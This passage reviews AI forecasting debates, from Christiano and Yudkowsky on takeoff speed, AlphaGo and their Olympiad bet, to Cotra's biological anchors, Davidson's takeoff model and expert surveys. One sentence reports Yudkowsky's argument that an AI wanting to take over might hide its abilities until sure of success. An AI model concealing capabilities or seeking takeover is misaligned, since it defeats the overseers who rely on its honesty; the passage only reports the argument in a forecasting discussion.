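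Christiano argues that investors seeking profit make sudden jumps in AI progress less likely. If somebody could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody else could have raised half as much to train one that could transform the world but not take it over, and would have done so for the profits. Similarly, he argues that before any AI is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and people will use that one too.

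Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern, and he doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about a third.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their exchange, Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions of a technology come first but says they need not have much impact. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it produced no useful power.

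The reactor also illustrates his objection about self-improvement. In the sum from the 2008 debate, each improvement leads to *k* more, so the total is 1,000 if *k* is 0.999 but grows without limit if *k* is 1.001. A tiny improvement in an AI could therefore greatly change what happens next.

Yudkowsky also thinks economic output is a poor warning sign. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so a better designer would add little to growth. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI was powerful enough to ignore regulators, and then expected everyone to die. An AI that wanted to take over might also hide its abilities until it was sure of succeeding.

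Christiano replied that AI could greatly speed up chip-making, mining, factories and software, even if housing and medicine hardly changed. He thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build such things.

Yudkowsky's main historical example is still the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Alexander notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, so a small change could make them much better at science. He argues that AI companies are trying to make their systems useful and would already have found any such easy improvement.

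Christiano and Yudkowsky pursued the point in a second transcript, joined by Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster of AI progress. Yudkowsky argued that if brain size were enough for intelligence, elephants or dinosaurs should have become intelligent first. Christiano thought elephants need big brains to run big bodies, and that chimpanzees were already exceptional. Cotra asked for a calculation of how quickly human intelligence should have evolved if brain size were the main cause, but Yudkowsky didn't have one. Without that calculation, the example can't show much about the speed of an AI takeoff.

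Cotra helped Christiano and Yudkowsky find a clearer disagreement. Both agreed that an AI that would take two years to improve itself explosively would come before one that would take two hours, but they disagreed about how long before. Christiano guessed that the time required might halve every year, which would put about 13 years between the two, so the slower AI would have finished long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky thought AI might go almost directly from being unable to do this at all to doing it very fast.

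### AlphaGo

Go was a famous challenge for AI because a player typically has hundreds of legal moves, too many for a program to examine every continuation. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs, guessed that it would take about ten more years for a computer to beat a top professional without a handicap, but it took less than two years.

| Date | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
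| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 |
| March 2016 | A stronger AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 |
| May 2017 | A later AlphaGo | Beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind reported that it had beaten the program that played Lee by 100–0 |

AlphaGo, built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. It then looked ahead along the most promising lines. The first network learned from records of games between strong human players, and both improved as the program played against itself.

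Extrapolating from past progress would have done better than Coulom's guess. Christiano and colleagues discuss a record showing that Go programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. (A stone is a unit of handicap, roughly the gap between one amateur rank and the next.) Christiano estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of 2012, and within one or two stones of the best humans. At the old rate, a program would therefore have reached Lee's level between 2017 and 2019. AlphaGo was one to three years early by this estimate, though Christiano later said he had underestimated how much progress it took to reach Lee's level.

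The lead looks much larger when the progress after AlphaGo beat Lee is included. Christiano used Elo ratings, in which a 200-point advantage means winning about 76% of games. He estimated that programs had earlier improved by about 200 points a year, and that AlphaGo Zero (which he called AlphaZero) was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of schedule.

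Christiano attributed at least two of those years to more computing power during play. He also thought that ratings based on a program's games against versions of itself exaggerate differences near the top. A gap of 3,200 points implies the weaker program would win about one game in 100 million, which nobody could check directly. At the start of the conversation he granted a lead of about five years, then raised it to between seven and nine, and finally gave ten as his best guess.

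Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen a measure in hindsight to make the result seem predictable. He considered going from strong amateur to top professional level in four years a huge leap. Christiano replied that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, so nobody had drawn it to make AlphaGo seem predictable. But AlphaGo Zero counts as a discontinuity even on Christiano's figures.

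### One programmer or a large laboratory

Christiano attributes the jump to investment. The best earlier programs were often largely the work of one person, whereas DeepMind had a big team and a lot of hardware. He says large laboratories "pull an AlphaGo" when they take over from individual programmers.

If a program's rating rises by 400 points whenever the total effort put into Go doubles, and effort had been doubling every two years, ratings would have risen by the 200 points a year that Christiano estimated. Under the same assumption, a laboratory that suddenly multiplied the effort by 50 would raise ratings by about 2,250 points. AlphaGo Zero was about 2,200 points above the trend, so the extra effort would account for the whole jump.

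Nobody has shown that Go ratings depend on effort in this way. Christiano admitted that he didn't know in much detail what had happened in computer Go, and that he shouldn't get too much credit for explaining it afterwards. His explanation is plausible, but the jump still happened. If he is right, we should expect other jumps in neglected fields that suddenly attract money.

He thinks AI will not be such a field by the time of a takeoff, because companies will have invested trillions of dollars in it. He would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if cumulative spending on AI research were only $100 billion and then rose to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky thinks the decisive method might come from a neglected corner of a rich industry, where somebody could spend a billion dollars before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Go shows that total spending on AI is the wrong figure to look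 at if one neglected method is decisive, but it can't settle the disagreement.

### What AlphaGo Zero learned without people

AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and at first played random moves. Its single network both suggested moves and estimated who was winning. For each move, the program looked ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. DeepMind then trained the network to suggest that better move and to predict the winner of each game. This improved the next search, which produced better examples to learn from. After about three days, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the program that had beaten Lee.

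In October 2017 Yudkowsky argued that this result favoured his side of the 2008 debate on more than the value of human knowledge. Hanson had also expected useful AI to need components from many companies, but one laboratory had pulled far ahead with a fairly simple system. Yudkowsky added that Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to far surpassing every professional in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. If ordinary research could produce such fast progress, he saw even less reason to expect self-improvement to be slow.

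Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to older tools for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, which beat any person at those tasks but didn't bring human-level AI close. He doubted that AlphaGo Zero was anywhere near the last such tool needed for human-level AI.

Hanson's reply is convincing about generality. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play unlimited practice games and score the results itself. Most jobs don't allow that. The reply is less convincing about concentration, because DeepMind had pulled ahead alone, but its lead was brief. In May 2018 Facebook released a program built from DeepMind's published methods that beat top professionals.

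AlphaGo Zero also comes closest in this history to the loop that Yudkowsky described, because its own play produced the data that improved it. But people designed the loop, and the program could not change it. The results show that feedback can be extremely fast when testing an improvement takes seconds, but not how fast it would be if each test required a new training run that cost millions of dollars.

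### Looking for a bet

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming credit for surprises such as AlphaGo without predicting the next one. In the comments under his *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045. He admitted that Yudkowsky could hardly win the bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

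They also discussed Codex, the programming model that OpenAI had released in 2021. Christiano guessed that its value would quickly rise to somewhere below $10 million a year and then double annually. Doubling from $10 million in 2022 gives at most $160 million in 2026. AI coding assistants now bring in billions of dollars a year, so if Codex stands for the whole category, his guess was much too low. Yudkowsky deserves little credit for this, because he had said he wouldn't be greatly surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years.

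The Olympiad gave them a more definite test. Each year the best school-age mathematicians from over a hundred countries attempt six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day for three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, and roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold.

Christiano first gave an AI less than a 4% chance of gold. He raised this to 8% after looking at past papers, because a contestant can sometimes win gold with only four complete solutions. The 8% covered the four contests from 2022 to 2025, for an AI built before the contest and working within its time limits. He kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem. He counted problem 6 as the hardest, but would use problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things).

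Yudkowsky gave "at least 16%" but had thought about the question less. He objected to an existing challenge's condition that the AI be publicly released before the contest, and said his figure was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano later acknowledged the confusion between that deadline and the 2025 contest itself in a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The two staked what Christiano called "epistemic credit" rather than money.

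### The results of 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 two DeepMind systems together solved four Olympiad problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. People had first translated the problems into a formal language. According to a LessWrong discussion, *AI achieves silver medal standard solving International*, one solution took minutes but the others took up to three days, so the systems exceeded the contest's time limits.

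The systems did solve problem 6, which only five human contestants had managed. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 was the one that counted under Christiano's rule, and neither system solved it. His exception was sensible, since he wanted to exclude problems that are hard for people but easy for machines. Still, a reader who remembered only "the hardest problem" would have thought the AI had come much closer to proving him wrong.

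A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Both used language models that read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary English, within the contest's time limits. The Olympiad's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers. OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its own, which is a weaker check, though it also published the proofs.

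Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, which was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. Because this was a combinatorics problem, it counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule, so the event he gave a 4% chance did not happen in those results.

A commenter under Christiano's post reported that the market on gold had resolved yes and that Christiano had confirmed the result. The deadline made no difference, because both systems existed before the contest and reached gold standard well before the end of the year.

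### One bit of credit

The bet lets a listener compare the two forecasters directly. The table assumes that she trusted them equally beforehand.

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Her odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI reaches gold standard | 8% | 16% | 2:1 for Yudkowsky |
| No AI does | 92% | 84% | 1.1:1 for Christiano |

The likelihood ratio for gold is 16/8, or 2, so even odds become 2:1 and her trust in Yudkowsky rises from 50% to 67%. A factor of 2 is one "bit" of evidence. Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit if there had been no gold, because both men thought gold unlikely.

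One bit is only modest evidence. Both men thought the event would probably not happen, and a commenter who gave it a 30% probability before the contest did better than either. The likelihood ratio favoring him over Yudkowsky was 1.9, almost the same as the ratio favoring Yudkowsky over Christiano.

Another reader thought even a factor of 2 was too much and suggested something more like 1.05. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had spent long on the question, so the result tests a few hours of guessing more than their theories of AI. Christiano largely agreed. He had written that a win should give Yudkowsky twice his weight, but he moved this to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to update much.

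### Early and sudden are different

Christiano had written in advance that if he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard" (fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that a gold medal by 2025 would suggest that progress depends more on how hard people work on a problem than on gradual scaling.

An increase from 30% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If his overall probability of gold was 8%, he must have thought it about 13% likely in worlds headed for a fast takeoff and 6% likely in the others. That is possible, but his own post gives reasons to doubt that the difference was so large. He wrote that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had been working on automated proofs. There was also hardly any trend to extrapolate. And Yudkowsky gave 16% because he was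 less sure that mathematics wouldn't improve suddenly, not because he had a theory that it would.

The date alone also doesn't show whether progress was gradual, since steady improvement can reach gold early if it is faster than expected. Here the best AI score rose from 28 points to 35 in a year, so a slightly worse AI did come first, as Christiano's argument predicts. Two rival companies then reached the same score within days of each other and missed the same problem, so neither had pulled far ahead of the other. A jump from no medal to a perfect score by a single company would have been much better evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

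Olympiad points understate the progress from 2024 to 2025. The 2025 systems were language models that could do many other things, they needed hours instead of days, and nobody had to translate the problems for them. A points scale also makes a big jump hard to see once a system is near the maximum score, so these results can't rule out such a jump.

A forecaster should therefore consider both the date and the path. Suppose she starts with a 30% probability of a fast takeoff and accepts Christiano's ratio of 2.3 for the early date, which alone would raise her probability to about 50%. She then estimates how likely an early gold was to come with a near miss the year before and a tie between two companies: 40% if a fast takeoff is coming and 70% if it isn't. These illustrative figures give a ratio of about 0.57 for the path. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.3, so her probability would rise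 to only about 36%.

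## Forecasts from computing power

Christiano expects AI to improve mainly through gradual scaling. If he is right, trends in computing power can help predict when AI will reach human level. Kurzweil used these trends to predict 2029, and other forecasters have used more inputs and better data. Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can score their dates yet, but researchers can already check several of the inputs.

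### Moravec and Legg

Hans Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power in the early 1970s, when most AI researchers thought their computers were fast enough. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought the field lacked theory and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec disagreed because his mainframe was far too slow for even simple stereo vision. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his estimates changed.

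| When | Operations per second to match a brain | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | An effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the hardware in about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer could do it in about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer would do it by 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer would do it by about 2030 |

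The last estimate, from Moravec (1998) in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, starts from the retina, which makes about a million detections of edges and motion ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second.

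Moravec's first date depended on someone funding a huge AI project, which nobody did. A supercomputer reached a trillion operations per second by 1997, but by then he thought matching the brain would take 100 times that speed. His last hardware forecast has proved quite accurate. A graphics card released in 2022 at $1,600, or about $900 in 1998 dollars, does about 80 trillion calculations per second, and several times more at the lower precision that suits neural networks.

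Matching the brain's speed has not made such a card as intelligent as a person, and Moravec didn't expect it to do so at once. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he forecast that hardware this fast would be cheap enough in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots with that much computing power to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. It is too early to judge that second forecast.

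Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, thought computing power would soon stop being the main obstacle and the harder question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean, with a 90% probability of arrival between 2018 and 2036. A commenter objected that anyone so confident should explain why other experts disagreed. Legg kept the same forecast at the end of 2011.

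He also predicted that the fastest supercomputer would perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020. The fastest machine that year reached a little under half that speed, and one exceeded 10¹⁸ in 2022. In 2011 he predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, but it was more than two years late and could not process sound.

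The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his current view. By minimal AGI he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do, and he expects full AGI three to six years later. If he meant minimal AGI by "roughly human level" in 2009, his forecast has barely changed in 17 years. If he meant full AGI, his forecast is now a few years later but still within his original range.

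### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but training one takes far more. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). The report forecast when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It measured the computation needed for training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3.

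Nobody knew how many FLOP a transformative model would need, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. She found several defensible answers, which she called biological anchors. The table gives each anchor's typical value and weight, taken from *Grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's guide to her draft.

| Anchor | Training a transformative model takes about as much computation as… | FLOP | Weight |
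|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain performs from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | training a brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | training a brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
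| Long horizon | training a brain-sized network that gets feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The other 10% covers the possibility that all of these are too low. For each brain-sized network, she multiplied the computation it does per second of experience by the amount of experience it needs. That amount depends on the horizon, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. The horizon can be as short as one sentence for a model that answers true-or-false questions, but it might be years for a model that learns to run a company.

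Cotra then estimated what people could afford:

- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double about every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen a millionfold.
- Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every 2 to 3.5 years.

Effective compute is the amount of computation people can buy multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Under Cotra's assumptions, it grows about 2.4-fold a year after 2025, and more slowly once spending reaches its cap. She calculated a probability of about 8% that it would be enough to train a transformative model by 2030, rising to 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

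In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. One reader found it odd that, if transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, these figures implied only a 20% chance of it in the next ten years, even though it would presumably be closer than ever.

### Davidson's model

Cotra's calculation leaves out any help that AI gives to AI research. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, included that help in a 2023 model in which AI also takes over work gradually. He guessed that, with the algorithms of 2022, an AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10³⁶ FLOP, and that one able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value, would need 10³², a factor of 10,000 less.

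Whenever the largest training run in the simulation is big enough for another task, AI takes over that task and people move to the remaining ones. When AI can do 6% of the work, investors realise how much money is at stake and spend faster. AI also does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, so each later task takes less time to reach. Davidson limits this speed-up by assuming that the tasks AI can't yet do slow down the rest.

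With Davidson's best guesses as inputs, AI can do 20% of cognitive work by about 2036 and all of it by about 2040 (the median was 2043 when he drew the inputs at random many times). He calls the years between 20% and 100% the takeoff. After these several years of visible economic change, he expects AI to go from human level to far beyond it in one to twelve months, which is a fast takeoff in the sense used here.

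Davidson's rough calculation shows why the last stage is so quick. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 years of work. He supposes that the work needed for a doubling will have risen a hundredfold, to 4 million years, by the time AGI exists. A company that trains its AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months owns hardware that performs about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. If each copy of the AGI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a tenth of that hardware can run 100 million copies, which do 4 million years of work in about two weeks. This assumes that the copies never have to wait for experiments. Whether the next doubling comes as quickly depends on how steeply the returns to research diminish.

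The model's structure also produces some odd results. A critic who read the code found that raising the computing requirement for the hardest tasks lowers it for the easiest, only because Davidson used one formula to space all the tasks. Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement for full automation to 10³⁹ FLOP but keeps the requirement for 20% automation at 10³² FLOP. The requirement for 5% automation then falls by a factor of about 12, and the investment boom starts about two and a half years sooner, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks.

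### Predicted and measured growth

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Scott Alexander used that comparison in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), a retrospective on Cotra. He found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They had ignored that companies would also train each model for longer. Their biggest mistake was expecting algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when Epoch AI's figure is 3 times.

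The effect is easiest to see in the time needed to go from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵, a mid-range estimate from Cotra's anchors of the compute needed to train a transformative model. If effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, this increase of twelve orders of magnitude takes 12/log₁₀(*g*) years. The last two rows of the table correct one input at a time.

| | Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years needed |
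|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 2.8x | 1.3x | 3.6x | 22 |
| Measured | 3.6x | 3.0x | 10.7x | 12 |
| Forecast with algorithms corrected | 2.8x | 3.0x | 8.4x | 13 |
| Forecast with physical compute corrected | 3.6x | 1.3x | 4.7x | 18 |

Counting from 2020, the forecast rate gives 2042 and the measured rate gives 2032. Correcting only the forecast's rate of algorithmic progress removes nine years of that ten-year difference.

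The 3.6x in the forecast row comes from Alexander and may be too high. It matches his figure for measured growth in physical compute, and Crox puts Davidson's original rate at about 2.5x. At 2.5x a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years, which gives 2050, almost exactly Cotra's median. If 2.5x is right, the forecasters' error was larger than Alexander's comparison suggests.

Faster growth shortens takeoff as well as timelines. Even if AI doesn't help with research, crossing Davidson's four orders of magnitude between 20% and 100% automation takes about seven years at 3.6x a year and about four at 10.7x.

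But a growth rate of 10.7x can't last indefinitely. Companies' spending has grown about 2.5x a year, and Crox estimates that after 2030 a leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for its next data centres. If growth stayed at 10.7x until 2030 and then fell to 3.6x, the twelve orders of magnitude would still be reached by about 2033, because most of the increase would have happened before the slowdown.

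### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks published between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but can't test their ideas on a model that doesn't exist yet.

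Her reasoning was sensible, but it made the estimate worse. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of her error came from this adjustment and the rest from the study itself. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between hard tasks and those that have become easy, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found the simple improvements.

Later estimates still disagree widely. The last column below assumes that physical compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year.

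| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | about 1.3x | 18 |
| Superforecasters, 2022, for image recognition | 1.5x | 16 |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020, for image recognition | 1.7x | 15 |
| Epoch AI, December 2022 | 2.5x | 13 |
| Epoch AI, the figure in Alexander's comparison | 3.0x | 12 |
| Crox's speculative figure for reasoning models | 10x | 8 |

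The superforecasters, generalists with strong records in earlier tournaments, forecast algorithmic progress better than Cotra did, but their spending forecasts were much worse. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that they expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, which was already too low by mid-2023. They also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090.

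Some of the disagreement about algorithms is hard to resolve because an algorithm's efficiency depends on the size and type of model. The transformer beats older designs in large models but does worse in small ones, so tests on small models understate its benefit. Other improvements help one family of models but not the next, so counting them overstates progress. Crox therefore also ran a conservative case in which algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year.

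The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the resources put into research. Crox reproduces a threefold yearly gain in efficiency by assuming that these resources grow 2.4-fold a year and that each doubling of them yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. If resources grew only 1.4-fold a year, the same formula would give a gain of about 1.5-fold. A slowdown in spending could therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

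### The 2025 re-run

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved the forecast date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Assuming that the best systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, with no other change, moved it from 2040 to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028. After allowing for rising costs, he described scenarios in which full automation arrives in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in 2035, with a mean of about 2030.

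Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, and takes this as a sign that Cotra's approach nearly worked. But those numbers account for less than half of the change, and without Crox's assumption about 2024, the model would still give a date in the mid-2030s.

That assumption is the weakest part of the re-run. Crox reasoned that the systems of 2024 had about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, and that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude. If those systems were already at 2.5%, full automation would need about 2 × 10³² FLOP, some 5,000 times less than Davidson thought. Crox estimated the effective compute of some of the systems from the prices their makers charged. He acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to ground in evidence, but supported it with tests in which AI matched skilled people on research tasks lasting half an hour or more. Such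 tests don't measure what share of a researcher's work the AI could take over. Crox thought 1% to 10% was plausible and even 0.25% or 15% was possible.

In his aggressive scenario, AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to doing all of them by the end of 2026, which now looks almost certain to be wrong. In the central scenario, AI can do at least 20% of AI research tasks by then. That will be hard to judge unless people agree on how to count the tasks.

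As in Davidson's original forecast, AI research in the re-run speeds up only slightly while people still do much of the work, and then effective compute rises by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. Growth data up to 2025 can't confirm that jump, because the jump follows from Davidson's assumptions about what happens when AI does nearly all the research.

### The dispute over biological anchors

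Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's method because he didn't believe that the computation an AI needs could be estimated from facts about brains and evolution. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would take until the 2050s, he argued, somebody would probably discover better ones first.

Alexander says Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did, but that the gains have come mostly from scaling existing methods, as she assumed. Alexander also defends the anchors. He says the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that using only the one he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the date.

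In a reply on the forum LessWrong, one reader disputes both points, arguing that a new approach did arrive around 2024, when companies began to improve their models by letting them compute for longer before answering. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Another reader answered that the new approach brought perhaps two years of progress at almost no cost, but that long computations soon cost more than hiring a person. Both may be right. Cotra's model measures training compute, so it misses these gains, but so far they seem to add to scaling more than replace it.

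The reply is more persuasive about the anchors. Combining several rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel and the product of five guesses is typically off by a factor of about five. Cotra's anchors differ by up to thirteen orders of magnitude. The largest depends mostly on her assumption that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm. If a method produces absurd values at both ends, we can't trust the middle just because they cancel. The middle anchor needs its own justification, and nobody has tested it. In Davidson's model, Daniel Kokotajlo put the requirement for full automation at 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while Davidson put it at 10³⁶. At measured growth rates, closing that gap would take more than six years.

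The blogger Nostalgebraist thought Cotra's elaborate model was mostly a way of assuming that computation would keep getting cheaper, since enough cheap computation would eventually satisfy any anchor, even the one for evolution. He also noted briefly that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks Nostalgebraist was wrong about the main point, because AGI now seems likely to arrive before the price of computation stops falling. But he thinks Nostalgebraist was right that one or two neglected inputs could decide the result.

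Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, though he had two more years of data. He also criticised her for using fixed values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation, which made the model's range of dates too narrow. Going by the table of growth rates, if Cotra had allowed for anything from 1.3x to 3x for algorithms, that alone would have spread the date over about nine years.

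According to the LessWrong reply, Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right. That conclusion is premature, since Cotra's median date is more than twenty years away. Most people in this debate now expect AGI much sooner, but they could be wrong too.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky accepts most of the specific criticisms of the model but still finds the method useful for setting limits on AI timelines. Cotra's draft gave people who thought transformative AI was centuries away a serious reason to expect it this century. It was much less useful to anyone planning for the 2020s, because it gave only an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, and most of the error in its inputs made that figure too low.

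## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Cotra and Davidson each built a model and chose its inputs themselves. Other researchers survey many people about when AI will reach a given level and report the median answer. Some also run tournaments with questions that resolve within a few years, so they can score the answers.

### Ninety-five old predictions

In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala drew on 257 statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950, that colleagues had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each one to a single year. More than a third of the dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern as recent ones.

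Predicting AI in twenty years is convenient for a forecaster, because the date is close enough to interest readers and far enough away that few of them will remember to check. This is a reason to be suspicious when the predicted date stays twenty years away for decades. It doesn't prove that anyone chose a date for this reason, and a forecaster who honestly expects AI in twenty years should say so.

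Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts predicted the same sort of dates as everybody else. BreezyScroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* still cites 2012 research to make the stronger claim that experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than the public's. Similar dates wouldn't show equal accuracy, and the reported similarity came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, found the error in 2016, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. When she sorted the forecasters by occupation, people who worked on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

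### Four surveys of AI researchers

Collections of published predictions leave out everyone who never published one, so AI Impacts emails people who have written papers for leading AI conferences and journals. It asks them when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone it calls high-level machine intelligence. The respondent counts below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and most of the dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the newest survey.

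| Survey taken | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey.) The distance to the forecast date shrank by 27 years between the first survey and the last. Eight of those years passed between the surveys, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The latest answer, 18 years ahead, falls inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be so common.

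AI Impacts published the results of its December 2024 survey in September 2026, almost two years later. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and kept 1,580 of them. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. A low response rate can also skew the results if people with strong views are more likely to reply. AI Impacts looked for signs of this in 2023 and found that most groups had replied at similar rates, but it can't compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who didn't.

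### The same people, fifty years apart

AI Impacts also asks some respondents when every occupation will be fully automatable. In the newest survey that date was 2098, 56 years after the date by which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

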